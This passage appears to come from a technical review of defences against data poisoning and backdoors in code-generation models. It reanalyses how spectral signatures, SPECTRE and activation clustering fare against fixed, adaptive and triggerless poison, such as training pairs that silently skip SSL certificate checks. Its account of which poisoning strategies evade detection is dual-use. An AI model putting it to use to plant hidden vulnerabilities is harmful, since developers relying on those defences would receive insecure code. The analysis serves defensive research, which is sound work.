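where the large Σ at the start of each term means a sum over tasks. The second sum measures how much the tasks differ from one another, and it would vanish if the defender examined each task separately. It is likely to be large. A model can only write an SSL context for one request and a sorting function for another if its representations of the two differ. The top singular vectors then mostly describe types of programming task, and two-means tends to separate, say, web code from file handling.

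Pooling also lowers the proportion of poisoned samples. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned plane images to the 5,000 bird images in CIFAR-10, they make up 9.1% of the samples labelled "bird" but only 1% of the whole dataset. The factor ε(1 − ε) falls from 0.083 to 0.0098, so the gap would have to be almost three times as large to compensate, even if the ordinary variance stayed the same.

Experiments in both 2018 papers seem to be evidence against this worry. Tran, Li and Mądry merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets" and poisoned it with pictures of cars, and their algorithm still removed every poisoned picture. Chen and colleagues merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 and detected the poison almost perfectly.

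However, Chen and colleagues give an explanation that limits what these tests can show. Their model did not have to tell a 7 from an 8, because both had the same label, so it represented them similarly. It did have to distinguish both from the 4s, 5s and 6s used as poison. A code generator is in nearly the opposite situation, because it must learn the differences between tasks, while a poisoned sample and its secure counterpart belong to the same task.

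Improta takes R(x) for the spectral method from the encoder, which receives only the description, and the attack leaves descriptions unchanged. After training, the encoder therefore gives a description the same vector whether the dataset pairs it with secure or vulnerable code. Training may still separate the vectors of poisoned descriptions from the rest, since this would help the decoder reproduce the code paired with each description. But the encoder would have to do this from the wording alone, and two very similar requests for an SSL context will normally get very similar vectors. If the poisoned samples are concentrated on a few subjects, the method might detect those subjects, but it would then flag their clean samples as well.

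Decoder activations can reflect the code itself, but the poisoned SSL sample differs from its secure counterpart in only two tokens, so averaging over the whole snippet would weaken the difference.

A defender could try grouping descriptions by subject in place of the missing labels. This would reduce the ordinary variance and raise the poisoned share within the targeted group. It works best when the attacker has poisoned a sizeable minority of the samples on a subject. If more than half are poisoned, any rule that flags the smaller cluster will flag the secure samples. If the attacker has replaced all the secure code on a subject, as Cotroneo and colleagues imagine, then ε = 1 within the group and ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² is zero, because the group has no clean samples to compare with the poisoned ones.

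### The latent separability assumption

Both methods assume that, in the model's internal (latent) representations, poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters within the class the attacker targets, while every other class forms a single cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

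*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding backdoored samples is an ill-defined problem unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. A group of unusual samples could be poison or an unusual part of the clean data, and the defender can't tell which from the samples alone.

Qi and colleagues discuss two reasons why backdoors often produce separate clusters. First, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the input. To label a plane as a bird, the model needs a very strong internal signal for the trigger, and that signal appears only in poisoned samples. Second, the model learns the backdoor as a shortcut that ignores the input's normal content. Because this shortcut is unrelated to the rule the model uses for clean samples, the model is unlikely to represent clean and poisoned samples in the same way.

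Neither reason applies well to triggerless poisoning. The description contains no trigger, and the model doesn't have to overrule anything, because vulnerable SSL code is still a response to a request for SSL code. The model can learn to produce it from the same features of the request that would lead to the secure version. This gives reason to expect that the vectors won't separate, but it doesn't prove that they never do.

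Even when poisoned data contains a trigger, its representations sometimes fail to separate from those of clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes tests in which the spectral method flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. Choosing 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images, but in most of the tests the method caught none, even though the researchers had specified which class to examine. They attribute this to the small distance between the poisoned and clean representations. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that images with subtle triggers, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, may not separate well from clean ones.

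Qi and colleagues then designed two backdoor attacks on image classifiers to test whether an attacker could deliberately suppress the separation, and compared them with six existing attacks. The existing attacks all produced visibly separate clusters, but the older detectors still missed much of the poison. Activation clustering removed all the poisoned samples for one attack and none for two others. Against the two new attacks, activation clustering removed no poisoned samples and the spectral method caught 13% and 10% of them. Without a defence, these two backdoors worked 76.5% and 97.5% of the time.

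The new attacks left some difference between the poisoned and clean samples. The researchers found it when they used their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to choose the best dividing boundary. Detection also improved when they planted many more poisoned samples. A successful attack can therefore leave a gap too small for these detectors to find.

### What robust covariance estimation can repair

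If a gap separates the poisoned and clean vectors, but not along the direction of greatest variance, better statistics can help. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the poison in image classifiers commonly lies in directions where the clean data varies little, as in the example with variances of 1 and 10. They therefore whiten the vectors, which means rescaling them so that the clean data has the same variance in every direction.

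SPECTRE first projects the vectors for one label onto their top k directions. It then estimates the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean samples, using robust methods that a small share of poisoned samples can't distort much. Next it replaces each projected vector h with

h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).

In the example, if the estimates are accurate, the ordinary variance becomes 1 in every direction, while the variance along Δ is still 1 + ε(1 − ε)g². With a gap of 10 and a poisoning rate of 5%, the variance along Δ is 5.75, compared with 1 in other directions, so the poison direction clearly ranks first. At a rate of 1%, it is still about 2, whereas the plain spectral method would have needed a gap of 30.

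The estimates must be robust because the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. If the defender used the ordinary covariance of all the samples, whitening would make their variance 1 in every direction, including the poison direction, and erase the signal the method relies on.

Hayase and colleagues tested this by leaving out parts of their method, SPECTRE. With 125 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger, the version without whitening caught none of the poisoned images, whitening with the ordinary covariance caught 51, and robust whitening caught 124. In the same setting, the original spectral method removed so many clean images instead of poisoned ones that the backdoor's success rate rose from 63% to 83%, while SPECTRE reduced it to zero.

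The final step scores each whitened vector. The squared length h̃ᵀh̃ gives every direction equal weight, which works when the poison spreads over many directions. The squared projection onto the top direction works when the poison lies along one. SPECTRE uses a compromise adapted from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). If Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data, the score is

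τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖₂ − 1) ).

The matrix Q gives more weight to directions in which the whitened data still has unusually high variance. At α = 0, the score is the squared length divided by k, and as α grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout and removed 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples, as in the original method.

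These gains depend on conditions that a code dataset may not meet. The guarantee for the robust estimates assumes that the clean vectors follow a normal distribution and requires on the order of d²/ε² samples for vectors of length d. The image representations had 4,096 dimensions and each label had only 5,000 samples, so SPECTRE first reduces the dimension to k. Even with k = 20 and ε = 5%, the guarantee requires on the order of 160,000 samples, so the theory doesn't explain the good results on CIFAR-10 either. No single k worked in all the experiments, since a small k can exclude the poison direction and a large one makes the covariance estimate unreliable. The researchers therefore choose k automatically, by trying many values and keeping the one with the highest average score.

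SPECTRE also works on one label at a time, and finds the targeted label by comparing scores across labels. For a code generator, the defender would have to apply it to the pooled data. A mixture of many programming tasks is unlikely to follow a normal distribution, and some tasks are rare. If 1% of the clean samples concern an unusual subject, and their vectors lie as far from the rest as the poison does, they add as much variance as 1% of poison would. Whitening amplifies both groups equally, so the method would flag these clean samples too.

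Whitening cannot create a difference between the two means either. It stretches the directions in which clean data varies little, which enlarges any existing difference along those directions. If poisoned and clean samples on the same subject have the same mean representation, Δ is zero both before and after whitening.

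## Tests of the two methods on code backdoors that have a trigger

When poisoned code contains a trigger, spectral signatures can find almost all the poisoned samples, but how many they find depends heavily on the kind of trigger, the poisoning rate and the detector's settings. Activation clustering has done poorly on code even when the poisoned samples contain a trigger.

### From images to code models

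Both methods did well in their first tests. On CIFAR-10, Tran, Li and Mądry needed only 250 poisoned images to make a classifier mislabel about 90% of the test images that carried the trigger. After they filtered the data with spectral signatures and retrained, the classifier mislabelled those images about as rarely as one trained on clean data. Chen and colleagues tested activation clustering on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. K-means put poisoned and clean samples in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

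Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi then tried spectral signatures on models that read the body of a Java or Python function and predict its name. Their triggers were pieces of dead code. Fixed triggers were the same in every poisoned function, while a small set of rules generated the grammatical triggers at random, so they varied between functions. In each test they removed 1.5 times as many samples as the attacker had planted.

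Using the encoder output of a recurrent seq2seq network, the method had a recall of at least 97% in 14 of 16 tests, but only 48% and 4% in the other two, both on Java. A second model, code2seq, reads a program as a set of paths through its syntax tree. With code2seq's encoder output, the method caught between 0% and 32% of the poisoned samples, while removing the same number of samples at random would have caught 1.5% to 15%. The researchers think recall was low because this encoder output is a plain average over all the paths, which carries little information. Using context vectors raised recall to between 93% and 98% at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, but only to 64.5% and 34.2% at 1%.

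Some later attacks were harder to detect. *BadCS* (2023), which concerns models that search for code matching a description, reports a recall of at most 28.85% for spectral signatures. It also evaluates a method that masks each token in turn, on the assumption that a trigger strongly affects the sample's representation. This method found many single-token triggers, but in pre-trained models it found none made of whole statements.

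### Triggers adapted to each program

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, designed an adaptive trigger, which renames the variables in each function differently. The poisoned samples therefore share no piece of text and are less likely to cluster together. They poisoned 5% of 300,000 Python functions and tested two tasks, predicting a function's name and summarising the function in one sentence. They removed as many samples as they had poisoned, so precision and recall are equal. The table gives the averages over tests with one, two and three singular vectors.

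| Trigger | Poison found, summaries | Poison found, function names |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Grammatical | 95.0% | 74.5% |
| Adaptive | 1.4% | 29.8% |

On summaries, the method did worse than chance against the adaptive trigger, since removing 5% of the samples at random would have caught about 5% of the poison. The directions of greatest variation presumably reflected some ordinary property of code, and the poisoned samples lay near the middle of its range.

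Even for the older triggers, small changes in the number of singular vectors or the poisoning rate had large effects on detection. With the grammatical trigger and function names, using two singular vectors instead of one raised the share of poison found from 41% to 91%. In the same task, lowering the poisoning rate from 5% to 1% reduced that share from 87% to 12%, and at 0.5% the method found no poison.

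Yang and colleagues retrained their models on the filtered data and measured how well the attack still worked. They also filtered the test inputs, and counted an attack as successful only if the triggered input got past the filter and produced the attacker's output. By this measure, the success rate fell from 100% to about 10% for fixed triggers and 12% for grammatical ones. Adaptive triggers still succeeded 93% of the time on summaries and 77% on function names.

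With the fixed trigger and function names, the filter caught 87.24% of the poison, and the success rate afterwards was 12.76% for two of the three models, which is exactly the share the filter missed. These models may have responded to every trigger that the filter let through, so the low success rates for the older triggers don't show that filtering removed the backdoor.

Activation clustering failed against all three triggers. Yang and colleagues used PCA rather than ICA to compress the encoder's output before clustering. The last column below is calculated from the other two and the 5% poisoning rate.

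| Task and trigger | Samples in smaller cluster | Poisoned share of that cluster | Share of all poison it holds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries, fixed | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries, grammatical | 42% | 12% | about 100% |
| Summaries, adaptive | 48% | 9% | 91% |
| Names, fixed | 36% | 12% | 87% |
| Names, grammatical | 39% | 5% | 41% |
| Names, adaptive | 46% | 3.5% | 33% |

In the first four rows, nearly all the poisoned samples ended up on one side of the split, so the trigger affected the representations. But that side also held too many clean samples for the split to be useful for filtering. A defender who discarded the smaller cluster would lose more than a third of the data, and at least 87% of the discarded samples would be clean. In the first row, the defender would also keep all the poisoned samples.

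### A search for better settings

Le, Le-Cong, Le and Xu suspected that spectral signatures had seemed weak partly because researchers kept reusing the same settings. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, they tested the method on models that summarise Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code and descriptions. Every poisoned function had a trigger and the same false summary, which claimed that the function safely loads something from the disk. Without a defence, all the attacks succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

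The researchers combined the three kinds of trigger with rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which gave nine scenarios. In each, they tried 28 detector settings: seven values of k, the number of singular vectors (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 and 50), representations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, and removal of either 10% or 15% of the data. To judge each of the 252 combinations, they trained a new model on the remaining samples. The experiments took 1,260 hours on NVIDIA A100 processors.

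The next table shows how often the attack still worked after filtering. The usual setting, which goes back to Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, is k = 10 with removal of 1.5 times the poisoning rate. (Of the two removal shares tested, one matches this formula only at the 10% rate, so it is unclear which share lies behind the "usual" results at 1% and 5%.)

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best setting |
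|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting was not the best in six of the nine scenarios, and that attack success in those six was on average 41.67 percentage points lower with the best setting than with the usual one. Their table shows lower attack success in only five. The sixth is apparently the adaptive trigger at 1%, where both settings stopped the attack completely and differed only in the quality of the model's summaries. The 41.67 average counts that scenario as an improvement of zero. The average improvement is 50 points over the other five scenarios and 28 points over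 all nine.

The improvement for the grammatical trigger at 5% is the most striking, because the same method either left the attack fully intact or almost eliminated it. But at 10%, none of the 28 settings brought the attack's success rate below 99%.

The researchers chose the best settings by testing each retrained model on inputs with the trigger. Only the attacker knows the trigger, so a defender couldn't have chosen settings this way, and the last column is closer to an upper limit on what tuning could achieve. Attack success after filtering averaged about 73% over all the combinations.

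The tests also seem to have used few inputs. The percentages for the fixed trigger at 5% correspond to 56 and 16 out of 57 inputs, and 4.29% corresponds to 3 out of 70. Samples of that size can show a fall from 100% to 4%, but they are too small to rank settings that differ by a few percentage points.

These results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found the adaptive trigger the hardest to remove. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, because Le and colleagues count only the triggered inputs that remain after filtering and leave out those the filter blocks at test time. They also suggest that the adaptive trigger needs more poisoned samples to work. At a 5% poisoning rate, their best settings left 0.33% of the data poisoned with the adaptive trigger and 0.17% with the fixed one, yet the adaptive attack failed and the fixed one worked 28% of the time. A trigger that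 is hard to detect may also be hard for the model to learn from the few poisoned samples that remain.

### How many directions, and how much to remove

The best number of singular vectors (k) depended on the poisoning rate. At a 1% rate, using 10 or more vectors left an average attack success of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for 3 or fewer. This is consistent with the covariance formula, in which the direction of rare poison ranks below many ordinary directions.

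At higher poisoning rates, the poison direction should rank near the top. Le and colleagues recommend a small k at these rates, but their evidence is weak. At a 5% rate, attack success averaged 75.9% with few vectors and 82.2% with many. At 10%, the averages were 90.1% and 91.7%. The 95% confidence intervals extend 6 to 12 points either side of each average and overlap almost entirely.

Removing 15% of the data left a lower average attack success rate than removing 10% (67.3% against 78.4%). How accurate the detector must be depends on the poisoning rate as well as the share removed. When 1% of the samples are poisoned, removing 15% discards fifteen samples for every poisoned one, so a detector eliminates the poison if it ranks all of it in the top 15%. When 10% are poisoned, removing 10% eliminates all the poison only if the detector makes no mistakes. This may be why Le and colleagues found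 the attacks at 1% the easiest to stop, even though rare poison should be harder to find.

Removing more examples than necessary did little damage in their experiments. Summary quality, measured by BLEU (a 100-point score for overlap with a reference text), generally changed by less than one point. A defender with plenty of data could therefore accept many false alarms, as long as they aren't mainly on one rare subject.

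Le and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion weights, at a poisoning rate of 1%. Raising k from 10 to 50 reduced attack success from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one. Attack success for the fixed trigger stayed at 100%. These percentages may come from a test set with eight triggered inputs, in which case the adaptive trigger went from two successes to one.

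### Why recall is a poor guide to the remaining danger

Because retraining is expensive, researchers often judge a filter by its recall. But recall measures how much of the poison the filter caught, and the new model learns from what is left. Le and colleagues therefore propose the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of retained samples that are clean. If the filter removes a share r of the data and has recall R, then

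NPV = 1 − ε(1 − R) / (1 − r).

Suppose a filter removes 15% of the data and catches 90% of the poison. About 0.12% of the retained data is poisoned if the original rate was 1%, and about 1.2% if it was 10%. The same recall can therefore leave ten times as much poison in the training data.

Le and colleagues compared the measures by their rank correlation with how well the filter stopped the attack. A rank correlation shows how well two orderings of the settings match, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. Over all the experiments, the correlation was 0.31 for recall and 0.76 for NPV.

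Much of this advantage comes from comparing different poisoning rates. When ε and r are both fixed, NPV and recall rank settings in the same order. Within the 5% scenarios, only r varied, and only between 10% and 15%, yet the correlation was −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for NPV. The formula doesn't readily explain such a large gap unless the true number of poisoned samples differed between triggers.

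NPV also leaves much of the variation in attack success unexplained. In two of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's code2seq tests, both at a 10% poisoning rate, recall was 97.7% and 97.6%, so the retained data was almost equally clean. The attack then worked 20.3% of the time with the fixed trigger and 0.1% with the grammatical one. At 5%, with a different target output, the grammatical trigger survived instead. In the Qwen test, two settings left data with the same NPV to four decimal places, but the attack succeeded 100% of the time with one and 50% with the other. Which samples remain seems to matter as well as how many, though chance differences between training runs may also play a part.

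Neither measure helps a defender choose settings, because computing them requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Researchers can use them to avoid retraining a model for every setting.

Le and colleagues also tested a third measure, which they call the "false positive rate" although it is the false discovery rate. If 1% of samples are poisoned and the filter removes 15%, even a perfect ranking has a false discovery rate of 93%, because 14 of every 15 removed samples are clean. Its false positive rate, the share of clean samples removed, is only 14%. The measure had almost no overall correlation with the filter's success (0.17). Low poisoning rates raise it however good the detector is, and the defence worked best at low poisoning rates.

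### Which samples the method gets wrong

Le and colleagues examined the errors of spectral signatures on the adaptive trigger to see why the method fails. They compared the poisoned samples it caught, the poisoned samples it missed, and the clean samples it flagged.

With CodeBERT's representations, the samples it missed were longer and more complex than the ones it caught. At a 5% poisoning rate, they averaged 164 tokens against 126, and 4.6 conditions and loops against 3.4. With CodeT5's, the missed samples were shorter and simpler, averaging 44 tokens against 59, and 1.5 conditions and loops against 5.0. At the other two rates, the missed samples were again longer with CodeBERT and shorter with CodeT5.

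The amount of trigger in a sample doesn't explain this. Longer functions have more variables to rename, so the samples that CodeBERT missed contained more trigger insertions than the ones it caught. Le and colleagues conclude that ordinary properties such as length can affect the representations enough to hide the poison or make clean code look suspicious. But their comparison leaves out the clean samples that the method correctly kept, so it can't show whether the false alarms were unusual for clean code.

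Because the two models show opposite patterns, applying the same length correction to both would help with one and hurt with the other. Combining the two models' scores might catch more, but Le and colleagues didn't test this.

### What a trigger gives the detector

Choosing settings is at least as hard when the poison has no trigger. The defender still has to set k and the removal share without knowing the poisoning rate, and has fewer clues about that rate. For backdoors, Le and colleagues suggest testing the model on data from the same suspect source to see whether it scores unexpectedly well. At a poisoning rate of 10%, BLEU rose from 17.7 to about 26, because all the poisoned test samples had the same easily learned answer. Triggerless poison has no shared answer, and Cotroneo and colleagues found that similarity to reference code hardly changed when they poisoned their dataset.

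Because the poisoned examples share an answer, these backdoors are also easier to find than the detection rates suggest. In Yang and colleagues' summarisation data, about 15,000 of the 300,000 functions had the same summary, so counting repeated summaries would have exposed them without analysing representations. Fixed triggers are just as easy to spot. When Yang and colleagues asked three programmers to look for poison, one noticed a repeated exception statement and found the other copies with an editor's search function.

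Spectral signatures don't need the poisoned examples to share an output, though. In some of their tests, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had the attacker put the word "new" in front of each function's correct name, so the poisoned outputs varied as much as the clean ones. Recall was still at least 93% with the better of the two representations, so the trigger in the input was apparently enough to detect the poisoned examples.

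In all these experiments, the attacker put the trigger in the code that the model's encoder reads, so the detector examined representations of altered inputs. Triggerless poisoning leaves the encoder's input unchanged. High recall on dead-code triggers is therefore weak evidence that the same detector would flag a training example that pairs a request for an SSL context with code that skips the certificate check.

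## Tests of spectral signatures and activation clustering without a trigger

Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering has reliably found triggerless poison in a code generator. The most direct evidence comes from Improta, who replaced secure training code with vulnerable code, left the descriptions unchanged, and ran both methods on three models. Spectral signatures did better than chance on one of the three, but the method may have been detecting the topics the attacker chose rather than the vulnerabilities. An older study of code completion, which used representations that include the code itself, had mixed results.

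### The dataset and the models

Improta enlarged PoisonPy from 823 descriptions to 1,335. Of these, 960 have only secure code and 375 have both a secure and a vulnerable version. The new samples came from public Python code and its docstrings. Improta inspected each sample by hand, sorted the vulnerable ones by CWE and wrote a secure version of each vulnerable sample. Some of the original descriptions hinted at the flaw, so Improta reworded them to keep a detector from identifying poisoned samples by their descriptions.

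The training set had 1,200 samples. Improta fine-tuned each model on a clean version and on four versions with 60, 120, 180 or 240 poisoned samples (5%, 10%, 15% or 20%). The published counts imply that the total stayed at 1,200, so the poisoned samples replaced secure ones.

Improta kept 100 of the 375 vulnerable snippets for testing. The sizes also suggest that the training set combined the 960 descriptions that had only secure code with 240 that also had a vulnerable version, since these add up to exactly 1,200. If Improta built the set this way, the 20% rate meant poisoning every training description that had a vulnerable version.

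Improta again tested CodeBERT and CodeT5+, and added AST-T5, an encoder-decoder model with 226 million weights trained using both the text and the syntax trees of programs.

### What the spectral method found

The table gives precision, recall and F1, in that order, for the poisoned samples. The last two columns give the F1 scores of a method that flags 10% of the samples at random and of one that flags every sample. These scores are calculated from the poisoning rate and don't appear in Improta's paper.

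| Rate | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 | Random 10% | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.14 / 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 15% | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.42 / 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0.34 | 0.25 / 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

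Improta doesn't state how many samples the method was set to flag, but the number can be calculated from recall and precision. Multiplying recall by the number of poisoned samples gives the number caught, and dividing that by precision gives the number flagged. In 10 of the 12 cases the result is about 120, a tenth of the training set. The exceptions are CodeT5+ at 15%, with about 107, and AST-T5 at 5%, with roughly 70 to 75.

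This apparent quota explains the result on clean data. Accuracy was 0.90 for all three models when the training set contained no poison, which Improta attributes to false positives. A method that always flags 120 of 1,200 samples must score 0.90 on clean data, so the score does not measure how suspicious the clean samples appeared.

The quota also limits the other scores. At the 20% rate there are 240 poisoned samples, so a method that flags 120 can't have a recall above 0.5 or an F1 score above 0.67, even if its ranking is perfect. At 5% there are only 60, so at least half of its flags must be wrong. The usual rule of removing 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples would have flagged 90 samples at 5% and 360 at 20%.

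A measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off would show whether a method performs badly because it ranks samples poorly or because its quota for flagging them is badly set. For data in which poison is rare, Hussain and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. Improta doesn't report it, so the best available test is the comparison with random flagging.

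### Which models beat chance

The next table converts the scores into numbers of poisoned samples caught. The chance column gives the average number caught by choosing 120 samples at random, with the range that would contain about 95% of such counts.

| Rate | Poisoned samples | Chance | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 60 | 6 (2–10) | 6 | 17 | 5 |
| 10% | 120 | 12 (6–18) | 6 | 25 | 10 |
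| 15% | 180 | 18 (11–25) | 9 | 45 | 11 |
| 20% | 240 | 24 (16–32) | 4 | 60 | 30 |

The method caught two to three times as many poisoned samples as chance at every rate with CodeT5+, but did no better than chance with AST-T5. AST-T5's result at 20% was 30 samples, which is within the range that random flagging would produce, though Improta sees it as improved detection.

With CodeBERT, the method matched chance at a 5% poisoning rate and did worse than chance at higher rates. Improta concludes that CodeBERT's representations don't capture features that distinguish poisoned samples. But if the representations contained no relevant information, the method should have caught about 24 poisoned samples at the 20% rate, not 4. The poisoned descriptions apparently lay closer to the average than the others along the direction the method examined. Filtering would therefore have raised the poisoned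 share of the data from 20% to 21.9% (236 of the 1,080 remaining samples).

These ranges are calculated as if the samples were independent. But descriptions of similar tasks have similar vectors and tend to rise or fall in the ranking together, so the true ranges are wider. The tests at the four rates aren't independent either if each poisoned set contained the previous one. Even so, CodeT5+'s advantage is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

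It is too small to protect a model, though. If 5% of the data were poisoned, filtering would leave 43 poisoned samples among 1,080, or 4.0%. Cotroneo and colleagues successfully attacked the same model with 2.9%. If 20% were poisoned, filtering would reduce the share to 16.7%.

CodeT5+'s F1 score rose from 0.19 to 0.34 as the poisoning rate increased. The F1 score of random flagging also nearly doubles over the same range, from 0.07 to 0.13, because flags are more often right when more of the data is poisoned. CodeT5+'s recall didn't rise. It was 28%, 21%, 25% and 25% at the four rates. Improta nevertheless takes the higher F1 score as a sign that the method separates the poison better when there is more of it.

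### Why the encoder can't see the flaw

Improta took each sample's representation from the encoder, which receives only the unchanged description. With the same trained weights, a poisoned pair and its secure counterpart therefore get the same vector, and no analysis of these vectors can tell them apart. If a dataset contained both pairs, a detector using these vectors would have to flag both or neither, so its precision on them couldn't exceed 50%.

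Training on the poison could still lead the encoder to give those descriptions unusual vectors, but only if this helped the decoder, and in many cases it wouldn't. Suppose every request for an SSL context in the training data comes with code that skips the certificate check. The decoder can learn to write `CERT_NONE` whenever a request concerns SSL, and the encoder only has to encode that subject, as it would with clean data.

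Training is more likely to change the encoder when some requests on a subject are paired with secure code and others with vulnerable code. To reproduce both, the model must distinguish the requests by their wording, and a model that sees a small dataset many times may memorise such differences. One poisoned request might mention a socket, and another might use "create" where a secure one has "build". Because these clues are accidental and differ from sample to sample, nothing makes them point in the common direction that the spectral method looks for.

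Any consistent signal must then come mainly from the attacker's choice of which descriptions to poison. Improta's attacker poisoned only descriptions whose code had a vulnerable version, rather than a random sample of the whole dataset. These descriptions concern operations where security mistakes are easy to make, such as handling user input or setting up encryption. Many may also come from different sources than the rest and have a different style. An encoder could therefore represent them as somewhat unusual even if all of them came with secure code.

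The flat recall of CodeT5+ fits this explanation. Suppose the method always flags about 60 of the 240 descriptions with two versions, whether or not they are poisoned. If the attacker poisons a random quarter of the 240, about 15 of the 60 flags are correct, and recall is 15/60, or 25%. If the attacker poisons all 240, all 60 flags are correct, and recall is 60/240, also 25%. The observed recall was close to this at every rate (28%, 21%, 25% and 25%). A method that responded to the poison should have found a larger share of it at higher rates, since more poison adds more variance along the poison's direction.

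This inference rests on a few counts and assumes that the training set has the composition the sizes suggest. Improta's data could settle the question by showing how many of the 120 samples flagged in the clean training set were among the 240 whose descriptions later received vulnerable code, but Improta doesn't report this comparison. If about 60 were, the method found the subjects before there was any poison. If only about 24 were, the number expected by chance, then training on the poison changed the representations after all.

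A list of suspicious subjects might still help a defender decide where to look. But it is a poor basis for deleting data, because removing the flagged samples would remove secure examples of the operations for which the model needs them most.

### What activation clustering found

Improta tested four versions of activation clustering on three models at four poisoning rates. Each version combined PCA or t-SNE with k-means or agglomerative clustering. The highest F1 scores were 0.40 for AST-T5 and 0.34 for CodeT5+, both at the 20% rate. CodeBERT's scores were often close to zero. No version was consistently the best. PCA with k-means did better on AST-T5 at the higher rates, and t-SNE with k-means sometimes did better on CodeT5+.

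At a poisoning rate of 20%, flagging every sample gives an F1 score of 0.33, and no random choice can be expected to exceed that. CodeT5+'s best result, 0.34, is therefore about as good by this measure as discarding the whole dataset. The spectral method also reached 0.34, but more usefully, with a precision of 50%. AST-T5's 0.40 is higher than any random choice would be likely to give, but it is the best of many results, and a defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned couldn't have picked it out.

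Even a detector that achieved that result would be a weak filter. Improta doesn't give the precision and recall for that result, but reports that over all the tests precision rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.5 and recall occasionally reached 0.6 or 0.7. A precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 score of 0.40. With these values, the defender would discard 480 samples, 336 of them clean, and reduce the poisoned share from 20% to 13% (96 of the remaining 720 samples).

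Accuracy on clean data varied widely. It was 0.39 for CodeT5+ with t-SNE and k-means, 0.45 for AST-T5 with PCA and k-means, and 0.99 for CodeT5+ with PCA and agglomerative clustering. Improta treats the low values as a sign of instability, since a good method should come close to 1.0 when there is nothing to find. But the method labels one of its two clusters as poison, and on clean data every sample in that cluster is a false alarm, so accuracy is simply one minus the cluster's share of the samples.

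The three values therefore mean that the "poisoned" cluster held 61%, 55% and 1% of the samples, so it was the larger cluster in the first two cases. If Improta had followed the rule that the smaller cluster is poisoned, accuracy could never have fallen below 0.5. The paper doesn't explain how the clusters were labeled. If the labels were arbitrary, some of the low F1 scores result from labeling the wrong cluster as poisoned, not only from a bad split.

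The 0.99 means that agglomerative clustering separated about 12 samples, presumably outliers, from the other 1,188. It doesn't show that the method detects poisoning better. If the split stayed as uneven after poisoning, the smaller cluster could contain at most about 12 of the 60 poisoned samples, which would limit recall at a 5% poisoning rate to about 20%.

Improta reports clustering activations from the model's last hidden layer, flattened into one vector per sample, but doesn't specify whether that layer belongs to the encoder or the decoder. Improta adapted the detectors from two existing codebases, one of which accompanies *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, where Yang and colleagues clustered the output of CodeBERT's encoder. If Improta also clustered encoder output, the clustering test had the same blind spot as the spectral test.

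Flattening may have caused a further problem. Yang and colleagues joined the vectors for 256 input positions, each about 750 numbers long, end to end into one vector of almost 200,000 numbers. Improta's descriptions average only 17 tokens. With inputs padded to a fixed length, the position of each word and the length of the description could easily have influenced the clusters more than anything related to poison.

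### Could a decoder's representations do better?

A defender can also run each training sample, including its code, through the decoder and record the decoder's hidden states (internal vectors). Unlike the encoder's vectors, these depend on the code, so they can differ between a poisoned pair and its secure counterpart.

They do look identical up to the flaw. Suppose two SSL programs are the same until one has `False` and the other `True`. The hidden state from which the decoder predicts this token depends only on the description and the code before it, so it is the same for both. The states differ only once the decoder has read the token. If δₜ is the difference between the two programs' states at position t, the programs have T tokens each, and the first different token is at position d, the average states differ by

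(1/T) Σₜ₌d…T δₜ.

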